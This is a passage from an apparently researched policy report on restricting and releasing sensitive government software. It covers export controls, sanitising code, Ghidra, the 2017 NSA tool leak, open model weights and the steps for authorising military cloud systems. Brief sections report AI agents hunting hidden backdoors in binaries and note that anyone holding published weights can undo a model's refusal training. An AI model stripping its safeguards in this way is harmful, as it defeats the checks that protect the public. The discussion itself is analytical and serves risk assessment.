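MCNP, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactor shielding and medical equipment, but similar calculations are useful in designing nuclear weapons. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory checks applicants and distributes the program under individual licences. It has offered recent versions, including version 6.3 from 2023, either as an executable alone or with the source code. The executable is enough to calculate how thick a concrete shielding wall must be. Applicants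 who want the source code will probably have to explain why they need it, and licence holders can't share copies with unlicensed colleagues. Applicants' citizenship also matters, because MCNP falls under export controls on nuclear technology.

These limits slow down students and foreign researchers, and they may protect less than they seem to. OpenMC, which researchers at MIT began in 2011, simulates neutrons and photons in much the same way as MCNP, and anyone can download its source code. It lacks some of MCNP's features and the decades of testing behind MCNP. But a foreign laboratory that RSICC turns away can still use OpenMC, so the case for a narrow tier depends on what MCNP offers beyond it.

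AFSIM, the Air Force Research Laboratory's framework for simulating battles, is easier to divide by classification. Boeing wrote the original program and delivered it to the laboratory in 2013 with broad rights, so the government can distribute it without asking Boeing each time. The laboratory has since given it to other parts of the Defense Department and to contractors who sign an agreement, but not to the general public. Users supply the scenario data and can add models of aircraft, sensors and weapons as plug-ins, which the program loads when it starts. A contractor can therefore add a radar model without changing the core source code. Because the framework itself is unclassified, an agency can share it with hundreds of organisations while keeping a Secret plug-in on a closed network for a few people. The executable is enough for users who need only the standard features, but a team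 needs the source code to change how the framework itself behaves.

### The export-control check

After choosing a tier, an agency must still check whether the recipients include foreign persons and whether export law allows them to receive the code. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a training text for officials who handle arms sales, treats international trade as covering information and software as well as goods, even inside the United States, so a conversation with a foreign person in an Ohio laboratory can be an export.

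**Which law applies.** The usual starting point is the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items on the US Munitions List and related technical data and software. If the program isn't on that list, it probably falls under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial goods and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear software may instead fall under the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Defense Department tells its staff to consider all of these when choosing a distribution statement.

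The Commerce Department has its own control list. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which determine which countries an exporter needs a licence to send the item to. A program that matches no entry is classified as EAR99. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or certain named organisations, or for prohibited uses such as missile development. The department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a particular company, and Anthropic received an export-control letter in June 2026.

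Under the Commerce rules, unclassified software that is available to the public without limits on further distribution is generally no longer subject to control. Exceptions include some encryption software and files that let a machine make gun parts. The arms regulations have a similar category, the public domain, which includes information that the responsible US agency has approved for unlimited distribution. The approval behind Statement A can therefore take technical data out of the arms regulations. But a developer can't safely post controlled military data online and then treat it as uncontrolled because it is public.

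Under US law, an organisation that shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in Ohio has exported it to the colleague's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a deemed export. Permanent residents count as US persons, so the rule mostly affects people on work or student visas. The Commerce rules apply it to technology and source code but not to compiled code. A visiting engineer might therefore lawfully run a controlled program at work but need a licence to read its source code, which is another reason to distribute the compiled program and the source code separately.

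The departments also treat dual nationals differently. Commerce looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department counts every country where the person has held citizenship or now has permanent residence. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the Commerce rules but both Iranian and Canadian under the State Department's.

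Suppose the contractor behind the radar simulation hires an Indian programmer on a work visa. She can work freely on the public calculation engine, but letting her open the aircraft file would count as exporting military technical data to India, so the contractor would first need the State Department's permission. The program's developers could instead give her a version with a made-up aircraft. She can't see the Secret threat file without separate authority to disclose classified information to a foreign national, which an export licence alone wouldn't provide.

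Breaking these rules can lead to prison. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see controlled data from his work on an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to four years. British law, by contrast, mainly controls technology when it leaves the country. Sharing it with a foreign colleague in Britain generally needs no licence unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction.

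### The federal rules on sharing source code

Since 2016, federal policy has pushed agencies to release code to wider tiers. *NASA Federal Source Code Framework Document for OMB M-16-21* (Duley, 2016) describes how NASA planned to carry out a White House policy of that year. The policy required agencies to make new custom-written code broadly available across government and, in a three-year pilot, to release at least 20% of it as open source. NASA had already released more than that share of its software each year since 2011. It measured the target by number of projects, so a short script counted as much as a program that took ten years to write. An agency counting this way could meet the target without releasing its most valuable code as open source.

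The SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024, requires agencies to store their custom-written code where staff at other agencies can get it, and to publish basic information about it so that people know it exists. Each agency still decides whether to release the code itself as open source. As of 2026, the law therefore requires something close to NASA's interagency tier for most new code.

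The Act exempts classified code, code that an agency develops mainly for national security systems, and code from the intelligence agencies. An agency's chief information officer can exempt other code for reasons such as export law or privacy risks. These exemptions cover much of the software in this section. AFSIM would probably qualify because it is used for military planning, and MCNP's export controls would at least limit how it is shared. NASA's exceptions under the 2016 policy were broader still, and an official could have used them to withhold almost any program. They included risks to national security, to the agency's mission and to its systems, and any case where its chief information officer believed that withholding the code was in the national interest.

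### Choosing a wide tier or a narrow one

The strongest practical reason for a wide tier is that other people can use the code. NASA says its catalogue helps businesses and researchers and encourages economic growth. Payload's *NASA Releases Updated Software Catalog* reports that the catalogue has grown to more than 1,200 programs, with nearly 6,000 downloads a year. Dan Lockney, the head of NASA's technology transfer programme, told Payload that every commercial space company uses its software. He has an interest in saying so, but even if he exaggerates, the benefit is large compared with the cost of making another copy.

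Wide release also lets outsiders check the work. An engineer at a university may find an error in a flow calculation that NASA's own staff missed, particularly if the source code is available. A narrow tier has fewer reviewers, and most of them may work for the organisation that wrote the program. Attackers can read open code too, so this argument is stronger for a program that calculates airflow than for one that controls a spacecraft.

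Administration also costs money. NASA estimates that a developer needs four hours to complete the paperwork for a release, and it forecasts 7,000 requests a year, which would take applicants a total of 7,000 hours. Staff then have to check citizenship, contracts and intended uses. An open-source release needs a careful initial review, but nobody has to approve each new user afterwards.

Release is hard to reverse. An agency can widen a tier later if a program turns out to be harmless, but it can't recall a copy from a foreign government. Agencies also have commercial reasons to keep tiers narrow. Marshall told NASA developers that the agency preferred not to release software as open source because it would lose rights, and that it preferred patents to copyrights because patents brought in royalties. By 2016, Duley was describing NASA as an early adopter of open source. Outsiders often can't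 tell whether an agency is restricting a program to protect national security, a patent or a contractor's investment.

Releasing code to a wide tier doesn't guarantee that people will reuse it, either. According to *Recommendations to clarify NASA open source requirements (2021)*, some of NASA's licence terms have discouraged people from adopting its software, and the maintainers of some Linux distributions have refused to package it. The paper recommends that NASA use an existing licence that both of the main open-source organisations accept.

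A wide tier seems the better default for most engineering software that contains no military data. A narrower tier seems better when a small part of a program would give an adversary something it can't get elsewhere. Developers can often separate that part, as AFSIM's plug-ins do, and release the rest more widely. Duley likewise recommends organising code so that NASA can review restricted modules separately and release the others.

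### How a wrong tier comes to light

Someone outside the normal process is often the one who notices that material has been released too widely. In March 2013, Representative Frank Wolf complained that NASA's public server for technical reports held export-controlled documents. NASA took the whole server offline and restored documents as staff reviewed them. Researchers temporarily lost access to a large library, most of it harmless, because NASA couldn't quickly tell which reports were in the wrong tier. In Roth's case, the university's export-control officer had warned him about the project before the prosecution.

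Release records make such mistakes easier to deal with. If NASA discovers that a program for US persons contains something more sensitive, it can look up who has which version and ask them to stop using it, which it can't do for a program that thousands of strangers have copied from a public website. However, records don't help staff find the mistake, and they are useful only if staff keep them. Duley reported that NASA's internal catalogue was sometimes incomplete because teams hadn't disclosed their projects to the officials who approve releases.

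Updates are another weak point. NASA's release rules don't apply to bug fixes, so a team can send a corrected version to the same recipients without a new review. This is sensible for minor fixes, such as correcting a misspelt menu, and it saves paperwork. But if a programmer fixes an inaccurate result by adding a restricted measurement, the new version belongs in a narrower tier, and it may go out without a review.

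A tier that is too narrow is much harder to detect than one that is too broad, because there is no leak to report and the engineers who could use the program may not know it exists. The Defense Department lets people appeal when it refuses public release, and a rejected applicant can ask the controlling office to reconsider. Both routes require people to know what to ask for, so the SHARE IT Act's requirement to publish basic information about code may expose more needless restrictions than appeals do.

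## Preparing a version for wider release

When only part of a program is sensitive, its developers can make a second version without that part and release it to a wider tier. Security staff call this sanitising. The original keeps its classification level, and the new version can have a lower one if it doesn't contain or reveal the restricted information.

### Taking the secrets out

Developers first separate the sensitive data and modules from the engine. In the invented radar simulation, the team only has to leave out the threat file. If the programmers had scattered the radar's parameters through the source code, they would have to gather them into one file and check that the program still gave the same answers. A restricted module takes more work because the developers have to define exactly what the engine sends to the module and gets back, then write a simpler public module that fits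 in the same place.

The public version still needs data to run on, so the team replaces the real parameters with invented ones based on textbook values. Altering the real figures isn't safe enough, because the change may be reversible. Suppose the threat file describes thirty radars, and the team disguises them by multiplying each one's power by 16. Range varies with the fourth root of power, so every range doubles. Anyone who knows the true range of one radar can find the factor and halve the other twenty-nine ranges. The country that owns the radars would also learn how accurately American intelligence has measured them.

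Secrets also remain in places that have no effect on how the program runs. A programmer's comment such as "lowered after the March trial" reveals that a trial took place and what it changed. A test case stores an input and the expected output, so a test written with the real threat file can reveal the radar's performance even after the file is removed. If the program rejects any power outside a narrow band, the real value probably lies inside that band.

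Version history is easy to forget. Programmers usually keep their code in a system that stores every earlier version, so a file deleted from the current version remains in the earlier ones. The simplest remedy is to put the cleaned files into a new repository with no history, although outsiders then can't see why the programmers made each change.

### Too much left in, or too much taken out

The team can test the public version by giving it to a cleared outside expert, along with everything public on the subject, and asking the expert to estimate the secret figures. If the estimates are close, the version still reveals too much. It may also reveal too much if its results closely match those of a real trial, since invented data shouldn't produce such a match. The name of a missing module can reveal that a secret system exists. Updates are also risky because a reader can compare two public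 versions and see what the team removed or corrected.

Developers can also take out so much that the public version is useless. It may fail at start-up because it needs a file that outsiders can't have. Or it may run but come without test cases, so users can't tell whether its answers are right. If outsiders can't reproduce any published result, they can't check the work, and the agency loses one of the main benefits of releasing it.

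An invented example with a known answer helps with both problems. The radar team could publish an example using a made-up radar with a power of one million watts, an antenna gain of 1,000, a wavelength of 0.1 metres and a weakest detectable echo of 10⁻¹³ watts. For an aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre, the radar equation gives a range of about 84 kilometres. Any user can check this with a calculator, and the example reveals nothing about a real radar or aircraft.

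### The paperwork for pyCMR

NASA has published its forms for a much simpler case, the release of pyCMR, a small Python library that searches NASA's catalogues of Earth science data. A team at the Marshall Space Flight Center completed NASA's *Software Release Request Authorization (SRRA) Form* (2015) in June 2016 so that it could release the library as open source. The form predates NASA's current release rules, but most of its questions would suit any agency.

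| Subject of the question | Answer for pyCMR | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Known export restrictions | None | They could rule out foreign recipients |
| Other people's software in the package | None | Its owners may forbid redistribution |
| Outside software that the program uses | Python and NASA's metadata catalogue, both listed as open source | Their licences may impose conditions |
| Embedded passwords or keys | None | A stranger could use them to log in |
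| Firewall details | None | They help an attacker map the network |
| Encryption | None | It can bring in extra export rules |
| Leftover sensitive data | Team consulted the data's owner | The owner is best placed to recognise it |
| Personal information | Team screened for it | Privacy law may protect it |
| Code review for remaining risks | Done | It may catch what the other checks missed |

NASA instructs developers to remove anything specific to the agency, including user names, internet addresses and computer names. A developer who reports no export restrictions must also get an email from the centre's export representative documenting this. However, the form has no specific question about version history, and most answers are tick boxes, so a careless team could complete it without checking carefully.

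The form was one of several steps NASA listed for the project. The team first reported pyCMR as a new technology, naming a civil servant as sponsor and listing the other software it depended on. Every contributor had to approve that report. The team then dealt with export control, engineering standards, accessibility for disabled users and computer security, and emailed the whole package to the release officials. The process involved at least six contacts for one small library. NASA was already simplifying it.

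Checking licences can take longer than any of these steps. Some open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes an improved version to use the same licence. If a program combines code under two different licences of this kind, its developers may have no lawful way to distribute it. Duley describes checking for such conflicts as slow and labour-intensive, and at NASA patent attorneys do it. He encourages developers to choose components with permissive licences from the start, which seems sensible because replacing a component in a finished program is much harder.

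Military software also needs a public-release review. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.29* (2014) requires a security and policy review of official information before publication if it concerns military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review gives approval on the secretary's behalf, according to the department's *DoD Member Submissions* page. The department's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) still cited the 2014 instruction, as amended.

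In an older directive, the Department of Defense told reviewers to clear material that discloses nothing classified, does not jeopardise the department's interests and describes official policy accurately. Those tests suit a speech better than a program, because a program may reveal secrets only when someone runs it. Software reviewers probably need help from engineers who know the subject. Doubleday (2019) reported in *Pentagon moves slowly on open-source software mandate amid security concerns* that auditors found the department slow to release code, which this need for engineers may partly explain.

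### How the NSA published Ghidra

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American networks, took on a far larger job when it prepared Ghidra for public release. Ghidra is a reverse-engineering tool that turns a compiled program back into something a person can read. Analysts use it to work out what malicious software does. The NSA's researchers had been developing it for about 20 years when the agency released it in March 2019.

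Ghidra, the NSA's reverse-engineering tool, was originally classified, and its first unclassified version dates from 2014. According to CyberScoop's *NSA puts ‘Ghidra,’ its reverse-engineering tool for malware*, military analysts and contractors then used it in sensitive but unclassified settings. Security Affairs' *NSA releases the source code of the GHIDRA reverse engineering framework* reports that its existence became public in 2017 through Vault 7, a set of leaked files that WikiLeaks attributed to the CIA. The NSA released the executable on 5 March 2019 and, according to its *Attention Ghidra Users* (2019), the full source code on 4 April.

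*NSA Researchers Talk Development, Release of Ghidra SRE Tool* (Sheridan, 2019), which reports on a talk by two of Ghidra's developers, says that two people reviewed every one of the tool's more than 1.2 million lines of code before publication. If each reviewer read 500 lines an hour, the two readings would have taken 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Comments in the published code still show that the project existed as early as 1999, which is harmless but illustrates how much ordinary comments can reveal.

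The NSA left at least three things out of the public version of Ghidra. Licensing problems kept out the original graphing package, according to the NSA's *Ghidra* release notes, and an open-source package replaced it in 2020. A tool for testing how Ghidra interprets individual processor instructions was still internal in 2020, though the developers hoped to release it. The debugger, which lets an analyst watch a program as it runs, was unfinished in 2019, and NSA developers officially introduced it in version 10.0 in 2021. None of these omissions seems to have been about secrecy. But Ghidra accepts plug-ins, as AFSIM does, so the agency could be withholding sensitive ones without outsiders knowing.

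NSA staff gave several reasons for publishing Ghidra. Rob Joyce, then the agency's senior cybersecurity adviser, told CyberScoop that he wanted people to understand its defensive work and that outsiders would improve the tool. He had also seen students use pirated software in hacking contests because commercial tools cost so much. Brian Knighton, one of the developers, said in an NSA talk that the agency wanted more trained people and a more level playing field. His colleague Chris Delikat argued that organisations can share findings more easily if they use the same tool. The agency probably lost little by releasing it, since Joyce said that Ghidra was no game-changer and that other such tools existed.

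Far more people downloaded Ghidra than its developers expected. Knighton had guessed 5,000 downloads in the first week. After five months the total was just over 500,000, according to CyberScoop's *NSA’s reverse-engineering malware tool, Ghidra, to get new features to save time*, and the team had accepted about 110 of the 150 changes outsiders proposed. By 2023 NSA figures showed more than a million downloads and 26 further releases. Universities taught with it, and New Hampshire used it in a forensic analysis of a 2020 state election contest. The NSA still maintains it, and version 12.2 came out in October 2026.

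Outside scrutiny had mixed results. The day after the release, the security researcher Matthew Hickey reported a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Help Net Security's *NSA unveils Ghidra reverse engineering tool at RSA Conference 2019* (2019) explains that it affected only a debugging mode that was off by default. The NSA's two reviewers had presumably read the faulty line, but a reviewer looking for secrets can easily miss a bug. Another flaw, which let an attacker bypass the login check on Ghidra's shared server, had been there for anyone to find since 2019. Lam and Nguyen describe in *All Your Reverse Engineering Tools Are Belong to US* (2026) how they used AI to find it.

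Ghidra also makes it riskier for other agencies to rely on releasing only an executable. Checking one moderately complex program by hand can take an analyst weeks, according to *OGhidra*, which describes a system that pairs language models with reverse-engineering tools. AI is reducing the protection that this slow work provides. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents Ghidra and asked them to find hidden backdoors without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tests in early 2026. Recovering a secret formula is a different task, but it also depends on understanding compiled code.

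### The NSA tools that leaked in 2017

The NSA had no chance to sanitise the hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put online on 14 April 2017. The tools' targets included Microsoft's software. Microsoft said that night that it had already patched the flaws they exploited (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*). *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* (IBTimes UK) reports that the NSA had warned the company but not the public.

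Many computers didn't have the patch. By 25 April, the security company mnemonic (2017) was relaying reports of more than 200,000 compromised machines. On 12 May, criminals or state hackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment. It crippled some 300,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals and post offices, according to Fortune (2017). The NotPetya attack followed in June. The Packt book chapter *Pandora's box busts open* puts the losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. NotPetya also spread by other means, so the leak did not cause all of those losses.

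The leak also harmed the NSA, and intelligence officials widely agreed that the damage far exceeded that from Edward Snowden's disclosures, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether a hacker or an insider was responsible. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said that after such a leak an agency essentially has to start over.

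Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws instead of reporting them. According to Fortune, American officials replied that they disclose most of the flaws they find. Both could be right, since one undisclosed flaw in widely used software was enough to make WannaCry possible.

### Why publication is permanent

Removing a program from an agency's website doesn't delete other people's copies. Ghidra's main licence, Apache 2.0, is also irrevocable, so people who already have the code could lawfully keep using and sharing it. In the 1990s, when the US government wanted a way to listen to encrypted phone calls, programmers published Nautilus, a program for making encrypted calls over a computer. Once Nautilus and a similar program were online, the government had little hope of stopping people from using strong encryption.

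Publishing a model's weights is just as permanent, and the preparation is harder. Nobody can read through billions of weights and remove the dangerous ones, the way two reviewers can check every line of a program. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, much as the radar team leaves out its threat file. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests protects less, because anyone with the weights can undo that training.

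The harm from publishing a model that helps people break into computers is also harder to repair. Microsoft's patch protected each computer that received it from the leaked tools that relied on those flaws. But a published model can be used to look for new flaws, so no single patch would make it harmless. Its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

Others can also make a published model more capable by training it further or connecting it to better software. Outsiders did something similar with the Shadow Brokers' files when they modified one of the tools to work on newer Cisco software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. A developer's tests before publication therefore need to cover what a skilled user could turn the model into, but they can't cover methods that nobody has invented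 yet.

These risks don't rule out publishing weights. Researchers can study a published model in ways that hosted access doesn't allow, and a model that adds little to what is already public may do little extra harm, as with Ghidra. But an unsure developer can start with hosted access, which it can withdraw, and publish the weights later. Ghidra spent about five years with a limited group of users before the NSA published it. Most AI models would be obsolete after that long, but a few months of hosted use could reveal dangers while the developer can still keep the weights private.

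## Authorising a system to run at each level

In the United States, an authorising official signs an authorisation to operate near the end of a process called the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, developed the framework to help agencies comply with information security law. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that an authorisation covers particular people using particular technology and procedures for a particular mission. Two units that run identical software for different missions therefore usually need separate authorisations.

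### The seven steps

Suppose an Air Force planning team wants to run the complete radar simulation, including the Secret threat file. The computer system that runs it counts as a national security system because it handles classified information. This category also includes unclassified systems critical to military or intelligence missions. The team would take these steps.

| Step | Who does most of the work | What it produces |
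|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The organisation and the program office | Named officials, a tolerance for risk and a list of shared security services |
| Categorise | The program office and the owner of the information | Ratings of the harm that a security failure could do |
| Select | The program office and its engineers | A security plan that lists the required controls |
| Implement | The engineers, often contractors | Working controls, with evidence for each |
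| Assess | An assessor independent of the engineers | A report on weaknesses, followed by a schedule for fixing them |
| Authorise | The authorising official | A signed decision |
| Monitor | The program office and security staff | Regular reports on changes and new weaknesses |

A control is a single security requirement, such as encrypting stored files or closing the accounts of people who leave. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and Carroll reports that most military and intelligence systems need several hundred. Which controls a system needs depends mainly on the ratings from the second step. For a national security system, the team rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high. The radar planners might rate confidentiality high because the threat file is Secret, and integrity high because a wrong range could send an aircrew too close to the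 radar. They might rate availability moderate if they could wait a day for an answer. The system also needs a further set of controls because its data is classified.

Carroll found that some assessors review only documents, some inspect the system itself and some settle the matter over the phone. Few people understand the RMF, the software, the likely attacks and the mission equally well. Assessors routinely ask for hardware documents that do not apply to a cloud service, and with an AI model they may ask for evidence that nobody can produce.

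The authorising official then has four main choices:

- **Authorise.** The system may run for a fixed period, usually up to three years.
- **Authorise with conditions.** The system may run, but the team must fix certain weaknesses by a deadline or limit how people use it.
- **Allow a test.** The team may run the system briefly, sometimes with real data, but not for operational work.
- **Refuse.** The system may not run, and if it is already running the team must shut it down.

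An official can authorise a system with known weaknesses. Contractors can assess the system, but only a government official can accept the risk. For example, the radar planners' login software might lack a recent patch, and the official might accept that for a month because the only terminals are in a locked room and every user has a clearance. The official may also authorise a system for a shorter period if the program has funding for only one year, because there may be nobody to maintain its security afterwards.

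Once the system is running, the team has to track every change. A significant change can send the system back to the authorising official, but Carroll notes that the rules don't define "significant" precisely. A team with an urgent fix may have to choose between installing it without a review and waiting months for one. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, yet many authorising officials still reassess a system only when its authorisation is about to expire.

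### Impact levels for cloud services

Many military programs now run on cloud companies' computers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, sets the security requirements for them. It has replaced its single guide with two, according to Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements* (2024). Cloud companies follow DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Military users, whom DISA calls mission owners, follow its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The latest editions appear to date from 30 January 2025.

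The impact levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours about a decade ago.

| Level | Data it may hold | Separation from other customers | Provider's staff | Usual connection for military users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-risk unclassified information that is not CUI | May share a cloud with anyone, including the public | Tier 1 check, any nationality | The internet |
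| IL4 | CUI and other sensitive mission data | May share hardware with other customers behind strong virtual barriers | Tier 2 check, US persons | A private link to the unclassified military network, through a monitored gateway |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal customers only, physically separate from everyone else | Tier 2 check, or Tier 4 with access to customers' data; US persons | The same as IL4 |
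| IL6 | Information up to Secret | Dedicated equipment in a facility approved for classified work, for federal customers only | Secret clearance (Tier 3) at least, Tier 5 for some jobs; US citizens | A private link to SIPRNet, the Secret military network |

A Tier 3 federal background investigation supports a Secret clearance, and a Tier 5 investigation supports a Top Secret one. At IL6, the provider needs at least five people with a Tier 5 investigation who can meet government officials to discuss sensitive matters.

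The radar simulation's public engine could run on an IL2 service, the version with the aircraft file would need IL4 or IL5, and the complete program would need IL6. Choosing between IL4 and IL5 is the hardest decision, because both hold CUI and the answer often depends on whether the system counts as a national security system. Carroll observes that commanders tend to think their own systems are critical. Experienced program managers often start at IL5, even for a development system that may not need it, because moving up halfway through is more disruptive. This is reasonable for each program, but it means the department pays for protection that some of its data doesn't need.

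DISA's requirements for IL5 are not entirely consistent. A general passage allows that virtual separation from outside customers may be enough at levels 2, 4 and 5, but the detailed rules for IL5 require physical separation from anyone outside the federal government. The detailed rule presumably takes precedence, though DISA notes that it is reviewing that part with the NSA.

An IL6 service is usually an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud, built on separate equipment. A feature in the commercial version may therefore be missing from the Secret one until the company installs it there and the department accepts the change.

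If someone puts the threat file on an IL4 service by mistake, that is a spillage. On an ordinary office computer, staff can remove the disk and wipe or destroy it. In a cloud, the provider's software may have copied the file to several disks that other customers also use, and nobody may know which ones. DISA therefore requires users who control their own storage to delete the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. They still have to find any unencrypted copies, such as one in the memory of a running machine. If the users hold the keys, they can do much of this without telling the provider that it had Secret data.

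### Systems above Secret, and "IL7"

DISA's cloud guides cover systems only up to Secret, but Pentagon officials now also refer to Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The department used the term in May 2026 when it approved eight companies' AI for classified networks. Google did not use it in May 2025, when its cloud for isolated networks gained IL6 authorisation. Palmer (2025), a Google vice-president, instead listed the cloud's Top Secret accreditation separately from its impact levels.

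DISA tells users with missions above Secret to follow existing department policies and notes that the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services at those levels. The rules depend on the data. A Defense Department system that holds ordinary Top Secret information still goes through the RMF, with the controls for national security systems. Special access programs have their own version of the framework. Sensitive compartmented information, which includes most raw intelligence, falls under the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 503 sets the policy for authorising systems that hold it.

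A military system that uses raw intelligence may therefore need two authorisations, one from a defence official and one from an official with authority from the Director of National Intelligence's chief information officer. A few officials hold both kinds of authority. Carroll expects double authorisation to delay more systems as the military uses more raw intelligence. If an intelligence agency gave the radar planners the raw intercepts behind the threat file, the planners might need a second authorisation even if their computers and software stayed the same.

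DISA has not published a list of requirements for IL7 as it has for IL6. A company that advertises an IL7 service may well have passed a strict review, but outsiders have no public standard to compare the service with.

### Provisional authorisations and inherited controls

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before it can hold military data above IL2. First, DISA's authorising official gives the service a provisional authorisation, accepting part of the risk on behalf of the whole department. Then each user's own authorising official decides whether to accept the remaining risk for a particular system. The U.S. Army's *ATEC Data Mesh achieves authority to operate at DoD Impact Level 6* describes an approval of the second kind, which in February 2025 allowed the Army's test command to analyse Secret test data in a cloud.

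A provisional authorisation applies to one service, not to the company that sells it. At IL4 and above, part of the military must sponsor the application. An accredited private firm tests the service, DISA's assessors check the report, and DISA's authorising official decides. At IL6, the agency that oversees security at defence contractors also takes part, because the company's buildings and staff need clearances too. Approval at one level automatically covers the lower levels.

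The user then inherits the controls that the provider has met. If the radar planners rent bare machines at IL6, the provider handles the guards, the hardware and the software that divides each physical machine between customers. The planners secure the operating system, the simulation and their own accounts. If they buy a finished application instead, the provider does nearly everything, and the planners mostly manage accounts and set rules for their users. The military also runs shared platforms, such as the Air Force's Platform One, which can supply more than 80% of the controls for software designed to run on them.

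Controls can be inherited through several layers of services, and a failure in one layer can affect the services that depend on it. Suppose a small company sells a mapping application that runs on a large company's cloud. The small company inherits the large company's controls but still needs a provisional authorisation for its application. If the cloud loses its authorisation, the application may lose its own too, even if the small company has done nothing wrong. DISA regards revocation as an extreme measure and tries to get the problem fixed first. It also expects six months' notice of a change of ownership, so that users have time to remove their data.

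New companies face a circular problem at IL6. Defence procurement rules generally require a company to hold a provisional authorisation before it can win a cloud contract. To get one at IL6, the company needs a cleared facility, but to get the facility cleared, it needs a contract that involves classified work. Companies that already have such contracts avoid the problem. Others can seek a waiver or offer a private service on government premises, which needs authorisation only before it starts operating. These requirements probably improve security, since the government learns a lot about a company before trusting it with Secret data, but they also protect established suppliers from competition.

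### When one agency accepts another's work

Accepting another organisation's security assessment is called reciprocity. It lets the second official reuse the evidence, but that official still makes a separate decision.

The Defense Department relies less on FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for assessing cloud services, as the data becomes more sensitive. At IL2, it accepts any cloud service that has passed at FedRAMP's moderate or high level. At IL4, it accepts a high-level authorisation but also checks the company's readiness and its staff clearances. IL5 and IL6 services need more testing against military requirements. DISA uses a civilian agency's authorisation only if an accredited outside assessor did the testing, and it warns that such an agency may have accepted risks that would be wrong for the military.

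Carroll gives three reasons why reciprocity often fails even between parts of the military, where it should be easier. Authorising officials want different controls and paperwork for similar systems. They often can't find or open each other's files, because every request needs manual approval. They also gain little from cooperating, because an official who accepts someone else's assessment may be blamed for a later breach. A 2024 department playbook encourages reciprocity and lets officials take disputes to the chief information officer, but program offices in a hurry often build a new package instead.

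Carroll proposes that once a system has met a published set of critical controls, an authorisation from any defence or intelligence official should by default let the whole military use it. AI tools would attack the system continuously to look for weaknesses. Nuclear command systems, new fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines would be exempt. This would remove a lot of duplicate work, but authorisation depends on the mission because the risks vary with where and how a system is used. A radar simulation that is safe enough in a locked planning room in Virginia may not be safe enough on a laptop near the front line, where the enemy could capture it. The proposal seems easier to defend if it is limited to units that use a system in the same way and in similar places.

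### How long it takes and what it costs

Nobody seems to know how long an authorisation normally takes. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no baseline for the whole process or for any step. People also start counting at different points. A program manager may start when the contract begins, while an authorising official may start when a complete package arrives.

The available figures come from particular organisations. A cybersecurity firm told Carroll that its 20 federal projects since 2016 had taken up to 36 months, and that problems getting logins or access to official portals had delayed more than half of them. At least one program found an authorising official with a backlog of more than a year. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that Army security reviews took six to eight months or longer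 for some companies. In *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026), an officer recalls that one Army team waited six months in 2021 for approval of a Covid-19 contact-tracing app because a single line of code had changed.

Cost data is no better. When the Government Accountability Office audited FedRAMP in 2024, estimates from agencies and cloud companies ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Part of that range reflects real differences between services, but agencies also counted costs in different ways. Some agencies told the auditors they wanted to use new cloud services but wouldn't sponsor them because of the expense, including extra staff.

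Much of the delay happens before testing starts. A newcomer has to find the right authorising official, and no central directory exists. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, for subjects such as aircraft, finance and logistics. Some of them keep their forms on portals that outsiders can't open. Contracts also often leave out the cybersecurity requirements, as they did for three of the five weapons programs examined in a 2021 audit that Carroll cites.

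Incentives make this worse. The authorising official is held responsible for breaches but not for delays, while the program manager is responsible for delivery and sees security as a burden. The official's safest choice is therefore to refuse or ask for more documents, even when soldiers are waiting for a fix. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software while critical fixes were awaiting authorisation. This is one person's account, but it illustrates a harm that never appears in the official's records.

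### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

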